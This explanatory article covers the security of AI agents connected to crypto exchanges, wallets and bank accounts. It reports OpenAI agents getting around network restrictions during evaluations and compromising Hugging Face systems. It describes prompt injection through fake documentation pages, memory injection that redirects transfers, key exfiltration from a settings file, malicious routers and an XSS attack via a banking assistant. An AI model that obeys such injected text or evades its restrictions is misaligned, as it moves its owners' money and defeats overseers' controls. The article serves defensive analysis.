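# AI agents with control of financial accounts: the security of exchange integrations and browser extensions

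## How does an AI agent get control of a financial account?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. In 2026, several cryptocurrency exchanges began letting customers connect an agent, usually a general assistant like Claude or ChatGPT, to a trading account, where it can read balances and place orders. Other products connect an agent to a crypto wallet. Browser agents, which read and operate web pages in the user's browser, can in principle reach any account the user has signed in to, including a bank account.

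The sums that agents handle are probably still small. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) cites a count by Keyrock, a crypto trading firm, of $73 million in agent-based transactions over the previous year, compared with the $14.5 trillion Visa processes annually. But Keyrock's count seems to cover agents that pay for things, not those that place orders on an exchange, so it is a weak guide to how much money agents can access.

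### The parts of a connection

A language model by itself only produces text. A program such as the Claude app, ChatGPT or a coding tool in a terminal gives the model a list of tools and checks its output for tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, such as "place this order" with the amounts filled in, which other software executes. That software, rather than the model, operates the account directly, and it needs a credential that the exchange accepts.

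One such credential is an API key, a secret string that lets a program use an account with a fixed set of permissions. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from programs.) Anyone who copies the string can generally use it. OAuth is a sign-in method that lets a user give an application limited, revocable access without sharing a password. The user signs in on the exchange's own page and approves a list of permissions, called scopes, such as reading balances or placing orders. The exchange then issues the application a token that works only for those permissions.

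The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an AI application find and call an outside service's tools. The exchange runs an MCP server, the application requests the server's list of tools, and the model receives each tool's name, description and parameters. One server can serve many assistants. According to The Paypers' *Binance launches Agent OS to connect AI tools to trading*, this benefits Binance's partners because they no longer need a separate integration for every product.

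An exchange holds its customers' assets and records each customer's balance in its own books, so it can refuse an order or freeze an account. A wallet is software or hardware that holds a private key, which its owner uses to sign, or authorise, blockchain transactions. Once the network has accepted a signed transaction, usually nobody can reverse it. Coinbase offers both an exchange account and a wallet, with separate agent connections for each, and the product names are easy to confuse.

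A browser extension is an add-on program that can read and change web pages with the user's permission. Some browser agents are extensions, and others are built into the browser. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model treats as an instruction from its user. It works because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of web pages all reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which text it should obey.

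### Four routes

People who work in a terminal can give the agent a local program and an API key. Coinbase recommends this method for coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. The user creates a key in Coinbase's developer portal and installs a command-line program, and the agent runs that program's commands. The key's permissions limit what the agent can do. According to Coinbase's setup guide, a key without the Trade permission cannot place orders, and one without the Transfer permission cannot move funds between portfolios, which are separately funded parts of the same account.

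Revolut X, the crypto exchange of the fintech company Revolut, has a similar program that adds a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key, which authenticates requests to the exchange but does not sign blockchain transactions, stays in a file on the user's machine. The user registers the matching public key in their Revolut X profile so that the exchange can check where a request came from. skills.sh's *revx auth* (2026), an entry in a public directory of instruction files for agents, assigns nearly all of the setup to the agent, including generating the key pair and storing the API key. It instructs the agent to ask only for what the user alone can supply, which includes the 64-character API key. A user who follows the instructions may well paste that key into the chat, though Coinbase warns its own customers not to do this with their secrets. A thief would presumably need the private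 key too, but it is stored on the machine where the agent runs commands.

To set up a remote MCP connection, the user adds the exchange's server to the assistant, signs in, and chooses what the agent may do and which portfolios it may use, without copying a key. The assistant keeps the resulting access token, and the exchange runs the server. Coinbase offers both this and a command-line connection, and the agent can do roughly the same things through either: trade crypto, futures and US stocks, and move funds between the customer's own portfolios. Neither has a tool for sending money out of Coinbase, except for payments of up to 5 USDC (a token pegged to the dollar) to approved data providers. Finance Magnates' *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs* reports that Binance's agents can use spot, margin, conversion and futures functions and move funds between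 wallets inside a dedicated sub-account.

Gemini, a US exchange, went further and made its whole trading API available through MCP, so an agent can do whatever a conventional trading program can, according to Gemini (2026). How Gemini authorises the agent is less clear. *Claude, Buy Me Some Bitcoin*, a post by Noda on an infrastructure vendor's blog, describes API keys, OAuth tokens and a cap on daily volume. Gemini's announcement mentions none of these, so the cap in particular needs better evidence.

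With a wallet, the agent proposes a transaction and the owner signs it. One example is Base MCP, a server for wallets on Coinbase's blockchain network Base. According to Base's documentation, the agent calls a tool such as "send" with a recipient and an amount, and the server returns a link and a request number. The user opens the link, reviews the transaction and approves it, and the agent uses the request number to check whether it went through. The user authorises the connection once but must still approve each transaction. But one approval can cover a batch of operations, including permissions for other blockchain programs to take tokens from the wallet.

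Coinbase's *Wallet MCP*, the current documentation for the same server, includes an instruction file for the model. The documentation explains that without this file, models might call tools that move money without warning the user, skip the approval step or invent parameters. A model can fail to follow the file, but the wallet requires a signature either way. Other wallet products drop this requirement. Trust Wallet's kit for agents, as Noda describes it, has one mode in which the agent suggests and the user approves, and another in which the agent has its own wallet and acts alone.

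An agent can control an account through the user's browser without the exchange's cooperation. After the user logs in, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request as evidence that the user has signed in. A browser agent works inside that session, so it doesn't need to see the password, and nobody has to create a key or approve scopes at the exchange.

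### "Buy 200 dollars of bitcoin"

Coinbase's remote MCP server is a good example because Coinbase has published a fair amount about what happens at each stage. Suppose the user has already connected an account and types the sentence above. The AI application sends that sentence to the model, along with the earlier conversation and the list of Coinbase's tools.

The model now has to turn five words into an order and fill in the details they leave out. It has to choose whether the order should execute at once at the best available price (a market order) or only at a stated price or better (a limit order). It also has to choose which portfolio should pay, and whether in dollars or USDC. The number has to go in the right field, since Coinbase has one for the amount to spend and another for the amount of the asset. At about $64,200 per bitcoin, the price on 18 November 2026, $200 buys roughly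 0.0031 bitcoin before fees. A sensible tool call would be a market order to buy bitcoin with dollars, with 200 in the field for the amount to spend.

In Coinbase's own tests, weaker models sometimes chose the wrong trading pair, picking ether against dollars when the user wanted ether against USDC. To avoid this, Coinbase advises users to name the order type, amount, currency and portfolio in a single instruction.

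The AI application may ask for confirmation or refuse before it sends a call to the exchange. Coinbase found that Claude on the web showed a preview and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT created the order in one turn. Claude's desktop app refused most of the orders that the web version created, though Sonnet 4.6, now an older model, was the exception if the user wrote out an explicit authorisation. Because the response to the same request on the same account depends on the application and can change with the next release, it is a poor safeguard.

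The application then sends the call to Coinbase's server with the token. Coinbase checks that the user approved this tool and this portfolio, and compares the order's value with any spend limits the user has set. If the order would exceed a limit, Coinbase refuses it and returns an error with the amount still available. These checks run on Coinbase's machines, where the model can't change them. They cover only permissions and spend limits, so an order the user didn't want can still pass.

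An order that passes goes to Advanced Trade, Coinbase's trading platform, which matches it with sellers. Coinbase then credits the bitcoin to the customer's portfolio. Nobody has to sign a blockchain transaction, because Coinbase holds the coins before and after the trade. The server returns the result to the application, which adds it to the model's input, and the model writes something like "Done, you bought 0.0031 bitcoin". Coinbase's order history is a more reliable record of the trade than the model's message.

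Coinbase's official ChatGPT plugin adds a confirmation step. In the example in iProUP's *ChatGPT permite comprar Bitcoin y operar con criptomonedas*, a $200 order appears on a card in the chat, and Coinbase executes it only after the user clicks to confirm. The card shows the estimated price, the fees and the total cost, according to CoinLab's *Coinbase adds ChatGPT trading with customer approval for each order* (2026).

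A browser agent instead carries out the request by reading pages, clicking and typing. It opens the exchange's website, finds the purchase form, enters 200 and presses the button. The exchange receives much the same web request, with the same cookie, as it would if the user had clicked. The exchange has no separate grant of access to check for the agent, and any limits it enforces only on agent connections do not apply. The agent can also use the withdrawal page, subject to any second factor the site requires. Attacks on browser agents begin in the model's input, which includes everything the agent reads.

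### The launches of 2026

Gemini announced its agentic trading on 27 April and called it the first such tool available directly through a regulated US exchange. The Block's *Gemini rolls out Agentic Trading* (2026) dates the rollout to the same day, though Gemini wrote that it had "recently launched" the product. Gemini's claim is limited to regulated US exchanges, and Bitget, which is based in the Seychelles, had offered MCP support since February, according to Bitget (2026). On 20 May Bybit (2026) announced a type of sub-account for AI agents.

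Coinbase gave agents access to its wallet first, through Base MCP, and then to exchange accounts, through Coinbase for Agents. Fortune covered the Base MCP launch on 26 May, and SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) dates the second launch to 11 June. SiliconANGLE wrote that users set spending limits when they connect, but Coinbase said a maximum trade size was coming "soon". In its post, Coinbase offered web users a connection by login alone, but a few paragraphs later it described a remote server with that same feature as still to come.

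Revolut X followed on 26 June, according to the announcement by Revolut (2026). The launch is sometimes dated to July, probably because of later press reports such as The Block's *Revolut integrates its crypto exchange with AI assistants as agentic trading spreads* (2026). Revolut advertises that users can place market and limit orders with plain-text commands. However, the listing for Claude, Anthropic's *Revolut X* (2026), includes tools for balances, prices, order history and strategy tests, but none for placing orders. Another tool provides the command for installing Revolut's command-line program, which can place orders, so trading from Claude presumably runs through that local program.

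On 20 August, Binance opened Agent OS, which supports ChatGPT, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor (Cointelegraph, *Binance opens crypto trading to AI agents with user-set controls*, 2026). Binance already had a hosted agent, Binance Ai Pro, which trades from an isolated sub-account with a key that doesn't allow withdrawals or transfers (Zawya, *Binance beta launches Binance Ai Pro bringing AI agentic trading to users*). With Agent OS, customers can bring their own agent and do more of the configuration themselves.

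According to EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* (2026), Coinbase added server-side limits on agent orders on 11 November and announced its ChatGPT plugin on 17 November. If those dates are right, Coinbase for Agents customers traded for five months without those limits, though they could choose permissions and portfolios. The Paypers notes that customers could already trade in ChatGPT through Coinbase's own custom connection, which did not require approval for each trade, and that the brokerages Robinhood and Public publish instructions for connecting their servers through ChatGPT's Developer Mode. Coinbase's custom connection is still available, so "Coinbase in ChatGPT" can refer to either that connection or the plugin, which asks for approval before every order.

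### Taking access away

Coinbase warns that deleting the conversation or removing the skill (the agent's file of instructions for using the exchange) does not revoke access. The exchange still has its record of the grant, and the AI application still has the token. The customer has to revoke the connection in the security settings of the Coinbase account or, for the command-line program, delete the API key in the developer portal.

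Revoking an agent's access stops only its future actions. Orders it has already placed stay open, as CoinLab reports from Coinbase's help pages, and the customer must cancel them separately. At launch, Coinbase suggested, among other uses, having an agent set limit orders that buy when the market falls by 5, 10 or 15 per cent. Such an order could execute long after its owner had disconnected the agent. Wallets have a similar problem with token allowances, which are signed permissions that let a blockchain program withdraw tokens later without a new signature. Disconnecting the agent does not cancel these allowances.

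| Route | Credential | Who holds it | What the agent can do | How to revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local program | API key; Revolut X adds a key pair | The user's machine | Whatever the key permits, such as reading balances and trading | Delete the key at the exchange |
| Remote MCP connection | OAuth token | The AI application; the exchange keeps the record of the grant | Use the approved tools in the approved portfolios or sub-account | Revoke the connection in the exchange's settings; cancel open orders separately |
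| Wallet that receives proposals | The wallet's private key, plus a one-time authorisation of the connection | The wallet holds the key; the agent does not | Read balances and propose transfers, swaps and other transactions for the owner to approve | Withdraw the connection's authorisation; cancel token allowances separately |
| Browser agent | Session cookie from the user's own login | The user's browser | Most of what the website lets the user do, up to any second factor | Log out or end the session at the website; remove the agent's access to the site |

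## Which parts of the connection have to be trusted?

A $200 bitcoin order passes through software from several companies before the exchange executes it, and a fault in any of that software could change the order. A trust boundary is the point where a system must check input from a less trusted part before acting on it. For an agent with account access, the most important boundary is the last check that the model can't change or bypass. The user has to trust whatever performs that check and everything that comes after it. Faults earlier in the chain do less harm, as long as the check covers them.

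*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, describes such a check as a reference monitor, a component that compares every action an agent requests with a written policy and permits or rejects it. The monitor gives no protection if the agent can take the same action another way.

### Where the boundary lies on each route

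With a remote MCP connection, the exchange's server checks permissions and limits. The user still has to trust the AI application to keep the access token safe, since a thief could use the token for anything the user has approved.

A local program can have checks, such as a cap on order size, but a coding agent can usually run other commands and edit files on the same machine. An agent that can change the program's settings, or read the API key and send requests to the exchange directly, can bypass the cap. It is still limited by the key's permissions, because the exchange checks those itself.

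When a wallet receives proposals from an agent, a faulty model, application or MCP server can produce a harmful one, but nothing moves until the owner signs. Security therefore depends heavily on the wallet software displaying the transaction correctly and the owner understanding it. An agent with its own wallet can sign without the owner, so only rules enforced by the wallet or its host can stop a bad transaction.

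A browser agent has the weakest boundary because it acts as the user, so most of the checks have to be in the agent's own software. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes some of these checks for its Gemini assistant, which is unrelated to the Gemini exchange. Fixed rules outside the model restrict which web addresses the assistant can open, because no detector catches every prompt injection. The user also takes over the browser for some sensitive actions. Google supplies both the agent and the rules, so the user has to trust Google for both.

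### What each party could do

| Party | What could go wrong there |
|---|---|
| User | Grants more permissions than the task needs, pastes a key into the chat, or approves a transaction without understanding it |
| Model provider | Its model picks the wrong asset or amount; an intruder could read the conversation and return tool calls of their own |
| AI application | Sends a call without asking the user; an intruder could use the stored access token directly |
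| MCP server or plugin | Sends the exchange a different order from the one requested, or returns false prices and balances |
| Browser and its extensions | Act inside the logged-in session, or change what appears on the page |
| Exchange or wallet software | Fails to apply a limit or displays a transaction wrongly; an intruder could take the assets themselves |
| Outside content | Has no access of its own, but can contain false information or instructions that the model follows |

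People who run coding agents sometimes add another party, a router, which takes requests at a single address and forwards them to several model providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second connection to the provider. The router can therefore read and rewrite the whole conversation.

Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports on a study of 28 paid and 400 free LLM routers, nine of which inserted malicious code into tool calls. In one case the changes began only after 50 requests, so a short test would have missed them. Seventeen of the free routers used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one router drained funds from an Ethereum wallet whose private key they had exposed as bait.

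The study concerned malicious code, but a router could just as easily change the amount in an order or the recipient of a transfer. The exchange would receive a well-formed request with valid credentials, and the user's software can't verify that the call it received is the one the model produced. Xie and colleagues propose running the sensitive part of the router in a hardware enclave, a region of the processor that the router's operator can't read or modify. This blocked all four kinds of attack they tested and added about six milliseconds per request. The enclave doesn't help if the model itself produces the bad call, a case they leave out of scope. Users whose application connects directly to the model provider avoid the router problem.

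### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing file. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

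Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the company, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. He favours using a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A customer could then pass on only the access they already had.

An agent with account access has much the same problem. The owner gives it authority through a key, an access token or a logged-in session. But what the agent does depends partly on text from the owner and partly on web pages, emails or token descriptions written by strangers. Its tool calls carry the owner's authority whichever text led to them, so the exchange finds the credential valid either way.

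Hardy's remedy is harder to apply here because it requires the program to keep the two sources apart, which language models can't reliably do. For that reason, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls them "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call. He also recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that has just read a stranger's web page would then be unable to place orders. This strict rule would also rule out agents that trade on the news, which is presumably one of the uses people want.

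The Model Context Protocol security guide uses the term "confused deputy" more narrowly, for attacks on proxy servers, which sit between an AI application and another service. A vendor that has fixed this problem may not have addressed the risk of an agent following a stranger's instructions.

### "The model never sees the key"

Makers of agent tools often say that the model never sees the account's API key or secret. CCXT's *MCP Server* documentation, for example, describes a program that runs on the user's machine and connects agents to more than 100 exchanges and prediction markets. The user stores the API key and its secret in a settings file under an account name, such as "binance-main". The model's tool call contains only that name and the details of the order. The program then looks up the secret, uses it to sign the request cryptographically, and sends the request to the exchange.

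CCXT signs requests locally. As with Revolut X, the signature usually only authenticates a request, but for wallet-based venues such as Hyperliquid, the credentials file contains a wallet's private key. No CCXT tool accepts or returns a key, and a filter removes secrets from results and error messages before the model receives them.

Local signing makes the key much harder to steal because the model never receives it. A prompt injection can't make the model reveal the key, and someone who gets hold of the chat log won't find it there.

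But an attacker who can influence the agent may not need the key. Once the user has enabled live trading, the agent can request an order and CCXT's program will sign it like any other. If the agent buys a thinly traded token at far too high a price, the money goes to whoever is selling. If the user has also enabled withdrawals, the agent can request those too. By default, CCXT asks for confirmation of live orders and makes the user either set a maximum order value or explicitly decline one. The settings file can turn both protections off.

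A demonstration by Google shows the same difference between protecting a key and controlling its use. In Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026), a customer with a $149 order tells a customer-service agent to refund $10,000. Google recommends that such an agent sign each change to the refund database with a key that never leaves a hardware module. If someone later alters a refund, the signature no longer matches. But a $10,000 refund that the agent itself requested would have a valid signature, so a separate gateway has to block it by enforcing a fixed transaction limit.

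The assurance also depends on what else the agent can do on the machine. According to CCXT, a conversation can never grant itself permissions, because none of CCXT's tools can edit the settings file. But CCXT supports Claude Code, which has its own tools for reading and editing files, and one of CCXT's tools reports where the settings file is. Unless something blocks access to that file, the agent could presumably read the keys or raise the cap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a related attack on Claude Code, in which instructions hidden in a code file led it to read secrets, such as API keys, from a settings file. It then sent them to the attacker using the network command "ping", which it could run without approval.

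Other programs and other people on the machine may be able to read the key too. In April 2025, *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, reported that many MCP servers relied on long-lived API keys stored in plain text, often in files that any user of the machine could read. The firm found that the settings file of Claude's desktop app could be read this way, as could conversation logs in Cursor and Windsurf, which would include any key a user had typed into the chat. Malware or a badly configured cloud backup could expose the same files.

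An attacker who can also write to the file could replace the owner's credentials with their own. Trail of Bits warns that the owner might then deposit money into the attacker's exchange account. The applications may have changed since, and CCXT, at least, warns users whose settings file is open to others. Trail of Bits recommends short-lived OAuth tokens with narrow scopes or, failing that, the operating system's encrypted credential store. CCXT's one-click installer for Claude's desktop app uses that store.

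### Who signs the transaction?

Key custody matters more for a wallet than for an exchange account. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, Algithami (2026) calls a private key a bearer asset, because whoever has it controls the funds, and contrasts it with API keys, which have a limited scope, using a weather service as the example. This comparison makes exchange keys look safer than they are, since revoking an exchange key doesn't undo a bad trade.

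*Using MCP with Web3*, a Google Cloud post (Delaroche, 2025), compares agents that hold a key with agents that only prepare transactions. In the first design, a company hosts the agent and gives it its own wallet. The user sends that wallet a fixed amount, which the agent uses to trade or make payments. The agent can't access the user's main wallet, so the user can't lose more than the amount sent. But the agent may trade badly or send its balance to the wrong address, and a thief who breaks into the host's systems could take many users' funds at once.

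Some people run such an agent on their own machine and give it a private key directly. Most crypto MCP servers at the time required this, and Delaroche recommends it only for tests. If the user asks to swap $500 for UNI, a crypto token, the agent could sell UNI instead of buying it, buy the wrong UNI token, or accept a final price too far from the quoted one.

In the second design, which Base MCP uses, only the user can sign. Delaroche considers this fundamentally more secure for most purposes and easy to add, since a server that can already sign transactions only has to leave out the last step. That seems right, though the agent can still make every one of the UNI mistakes. The user can notice them before signing, but only if the wallet's display is clear and the user reads it.

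The drawback is that nothing happens while the user is away. Delaroche accepts that agents which pay other agents for services will need their own money, and suggests using the second design to fund them safely. The two designs work well together because the owner signs one transfer of a sum they can afford, and the agent can then spend it freely.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, and that security must not depend on its good behaviour. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) agrees, comparing the model to a computer user who might fall for a phishing email. An operating system should stay secure even if its user is fooled, and an agent's protections should hold even if an attacker controls the model's output.

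The evidence for this is mainly the record of attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that attackers have repeatedly got past defences built into models, first in image recognition and then in language models. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Anthropic's browser agent Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days. An independent check can also reject an order that exceeds a limit without having to establish whether the cause was an injection, a misread amount or a goal of the model's own.

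The position paper says that defences in the model can substantially reduce successful attacks but are not enough on their own, because a model's behaviour can vary from one run to the next and a small change in the input can produce a forbidden action. It also rejects using a second model as the only check, since an attacker can try to fool both.

A more worrying objection is that capable agents will break through the external checks as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A later revision of the paper attributes this to incomplete checks, because a shared service for downloading software packages could make outside requests for the agents. That explanation is plausible but not very reassuring, because if OpenAI can overlook such a path, someone running a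 coding agent on a home computer that also holds an exchange key probably can too.

The main drawback of distrusting the model is that the agent has less autonomy. Software can enforce "no more than $200 a day" or "only bitcoin and ether", but it can't enforce "only sensible trades". The paper acknowledges that turning a user's wishes into enforceable rules remains an open problem, and that strict rules can block legitimate work. An agent with a $200 daily limit can't take advantage of a crash, and one that needs a signature for every trade can't do much overnight. David C goes further and suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Most people with an exchange account face a less stark choice, since they can decide how much of their money the agent can reach.

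## What makes an agent move money its owner did not want moved?

An unwanted trade or transfer can have any of four causes. A stranger can feed the model text that it treats as an instruction or as fact. Someone can plant a false record in the agent's memory, where it affects later transactions. The model, or the software around it, can make a plain mistake. The model can also conclude that it may spend funds it has no permission to spend.

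Even the owner may not know afterwards whether the agent was tricked or someone broke into its systems. In March 2025 aixbt, a crypto trading account on X that presents itself as an AI agent, lost about 55.5 ether (roughly $100,000). According to Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, the account posted that someone had "baited" it into sending the money. A person affiliated with the project said instead that an intruder had got into a dashboard and queued two malicious replies. If that is right, this was an ordinary break-in, and a better model would probably not have prevented it. The team had a reason to deny that strangers could fool its agent, but the agent's version is hardly better evidence, since it also put the loss at only 30 ether.

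### Injected text

Criminals have started writing web pages to trick AI agents into making payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security firm Zscaler, describes a site that poses as documentation for a Python library. The attacker filled it with search terms so that agents looking up a coding error would find it. Instructions hidden from human visitors tell the agent to fix the error by buying a $3 developer licence. The same offer appears in the page's metadata, a structured description for search engines, which some agents may trust more than ordinary text. The agent can pay through a card checkout or send about 0.0012 ether to the attacker's wallet, and it gets a fake API key in return.

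To find out whether this works, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 language models. The test used a sandbox with no real money, and Zscaler set no spending limit, to measure the most an attacker could gain. The agent's instructions described an independent assistant for programmers that chooses its own tools, but gave no guidance on when to pay for something. Four models paid: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

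The other 22 models did not pay, which is fairly encouraging. But Zscaler doesn't report how often it ran each model, and a model that refuses once may pay on another attempt. We also can't learn much from the test about how often agents pay in practice. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the sums the site asks for, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. The case provides good evidence that someone is trying to get agents to pay, but no evidence that an agent outside the laboratory has done so.

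Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that he suspects the attacker chose sums of $1 to $5 because they are too small to set off fraud alerts or worry the user, and well within the spending limits agents typically have. An agent with a limit of $200 a day could buy the $3 licence 66 times before the limit stopped it. The attacker needs many victims to make much money this way, and seems to be seeking them. Zscaler found ten code repositories from the same attacker on GitHub, which link to similar sites, some of which ask for a small payment to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis.

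The fake documentation page is partly an ordinary scam, because it shows human visitors the same demand for payment. A model that paid may have obeyed the hidden instructions, or it may have believed that the library needed a licence. Zscaler's test can't show which happened. The difference matters because a model that had learned never to follow instructions on web pages could still believe a false claim about a fee.

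Zscaler's second example shows how much a model's answer can depend on the other pages it sees. The site imitates DeBank, a service for tracking crypto holdings, and contains hidden text telling the model to rank the fake address first. Zscaler took away the payment tools and asked the same 26 models which addresses they could trust. None of them accepted the fake when they also had the official site to compare. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web pages but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw only the fake page. No money moved in this test, but a user who trusted the answer might then connect a wallet to the site. Giving the agent the correct address beforehand takes little effort, and it prevented these errors in this test.

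A trading agent reads much more than web pages. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 papers, protocol documents and other sources on agents that trade and pay. It lists news articles, social media posts and market data as possible carriers of injected text. Token names, descriptions of blockchain programs, transaction notes and messages from other agents can also carry it. Text in one browser tab may affect what a browser agent does in another.

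An attacker who already holds a token can also profit if injected text leads many agents to buy it. Filtering the agent's input is difficult in finance because urgent language may be information the agent needs. Mao and colleagues give the example that a filter might remove a headline about a "crash" as a suspected attack when it is important market news.

### An attack through a bank transfer

The text can also arrive with a payment. *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how the security firm Positive Security tested the AI assistant that its own business bank had added to online banking. The assistant could read the customer's transactions and take actions such as adding a payee. The firm found that the bank's website displayed the assistant's answers without making any program code in them harmless. This kind of flaw, called cross-site scripting (XSS), lets an attacker's code run inside another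 organisation's page as if it belonged there.

The attacker therefore had to get some code into an answer. One way was to send the customer a PDF invoice with invisible text. If the customer uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee, the code ran. The other way was to put the code in payment references, the short notes that accompany a transfer. Two transfers of one cent each were enough, and the assistant would read the notes when the customer asked about recent transactions.

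The second attack would have been very unlikely to work on a conventional banking website, because the European transfer system limits a reference to 140 characters and forbids some of the characters that web code needs. The assistant could restore those characters itself, so the format did not block the code.

For two cents, the attacker could send requests to the bank from within the customer's logged-in session. Positive Security says that only the bank's second authentication factor would then have prevented the attacker from taking the money. Its researchers only retrieved the customer's email address. In their demonstration of the transfer attack, they also repeated some of the instructions in their own request to the assistant, because they were wary of sending many suspicious payments through a live bank. The demonstration therefore shows that a payment reference can carry such code,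 but is weaker evidence that an innocent question would trigger it. The invoice attack, by contrast, worked with an ordinary request.

The bank's filters blocked one well-known form of the code but let a less familiar one through. Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July and followed up two days later. The bank acknowledged the report that afternoon and said about two and a half hours later that the flaw should be fixed. A quick retest suggested that the website now displayed the assistant's answers as plain text. The assistant never moved money in this attack. It passed a stranger's text to a web page that treated it as code, so the bank could fix the flaw without making the model more resistant to manipulation.

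### Corrupted memory

An injected instruction often affects the model only while the text containing it is in the model's input. But many agents have a memory, a stored record of earlier conversations and transactions that the software adds to the model's input in later sessions. If an attacker adds a false entry to this memory, it can affect transactions long after the attack, including those of users who never saw the attacker's message.

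Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested this in March 2025 on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that post on social media and handle crypto. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million at the time. The researchers define the context as everything that reaches the model at a given moment, written *c* = (*p*, *d*, *k*, *h*), where *p* is users' prompts, *d* is outside data such as web pages, *k* is fixed knowledge and *h* is the agent's history. The model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions given *c*, and the agent carries out the most probable one.

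An attacker succeeds by adding something to the agent's context that makes the wrong action likely. Prompt injection adds it to the prompt or to external data the agent reads, and memory injection adds it to the agent's stored history. The model has more reason to trust the history, because it looks like a record of what the agent and its owner have already done.

The researchers first tried a simple prompt injection. They gave an ElizaOS agent a wallet and an X account, then asked it for 0.001 ether in a reply on X. The agent sent the money on a test network, and it sent real ether when they repeated the attack. The attacker needed only an X account. Marking such replies as outside data and telling the model not to obey them stopped this attack.

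That defence failed if the bot's owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel. ElizaOS stored a record of the transfer and included it in the model's prompt when the stranger's request arrived. The researchers think the request then looked consistent with what the agent had done before. None of the prompt-based defences they tried on X blocked the request in that situation, even though nobody had yet falsified the agent's memory.

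The next attack planted a false record in an agent's history to redirect later transfers. ElizaOS kept one history for all its users and connected services, so a message on Discord could affect a transfer that someone else requested on X. The attacker only had to send the bot a message that ended with a harmless question. The bot answered the question and stored the whole message, including an invented exchange about where to send funds. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the bot sent test ether to the attacker's address.

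A harder version of the attack requires writing directly to the agent's database, which may be possible if the owner has misconfigured its online storage. The researchers planted an entry this way in an agent for Cosmos, another blockchain network. A user then named a recipient for a test transfer, and the agent sent the tokens to the attacker instead. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the model, as CCXT does, but this did not prevent the attack.

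Patlan and colleagues tested how well models resist attacks, using more than 150 simulated tasks, such as transferring tokens, trading them and voting in blockchain organisations, and over 500 attacks. They compared GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the multi-step tasks. The more capable models were better at resisting both prompt injection and memory injection. Prompt injection almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but memory injection still succeeded 55.1 per cent of the time on the strongest model.

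The benchmark inserts the false record directly into the model's input, so that figure measures what happens once an attacker has got something into memory, not the chance that a stranger can rob the agent. Getting something into ElizaOS's memory took one message. A personal assistant that stores only its owner's conversations should be harder to reach, but not impossible, because what it stores may include things it has read. Patlan and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration that outside text could add false entries to ChatGPT's long-term memory.

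The comparison may also slightly overstate the danger of attacks on memory relative to prompt injection. The prompt injections used a wrapper, taken from a public benchmark, that addressed the model and the user by name and announced an important message. The researchers chose it because it had the highest success rate in earlier tests, but it is conspicuous, and newer models may have learned to recognise it.

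The researchers first tried defences that work through the model's instructions. They marked retrieved text as data, warned the model about harmful instructions, and in one version told it to ask the user before any financial transaction. These defences worked well against prompt injection but much less well against false memories, especially persuasive ones. One planted record stated that the action was already approved and needed no confirmation. The model could ignore the rule about asking the user because the rule was only another sentence in its input.

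Additional training worked much better than instructions. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 2,200 blockchain requests with memory attacks added and on 3,000 ordinary tasks. The training reduced the success rate of 121 memory attacks from 85.1 to 1.7 per cent and raised the share of tasks the model completed correctly under attack from 44.6 to 85.1 per cent. Instructions alone stopped only around 30 per cent of the attacks on the untrained model.

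This effect is large, but it was measured in a narrow test of 31 single-step tasks. A real agent might check a balance, read the news and compare prices before it trades. The training data also contained attacks of the same general kind as the test. An attacker who knew about the training would presumably write a different kind of false record.

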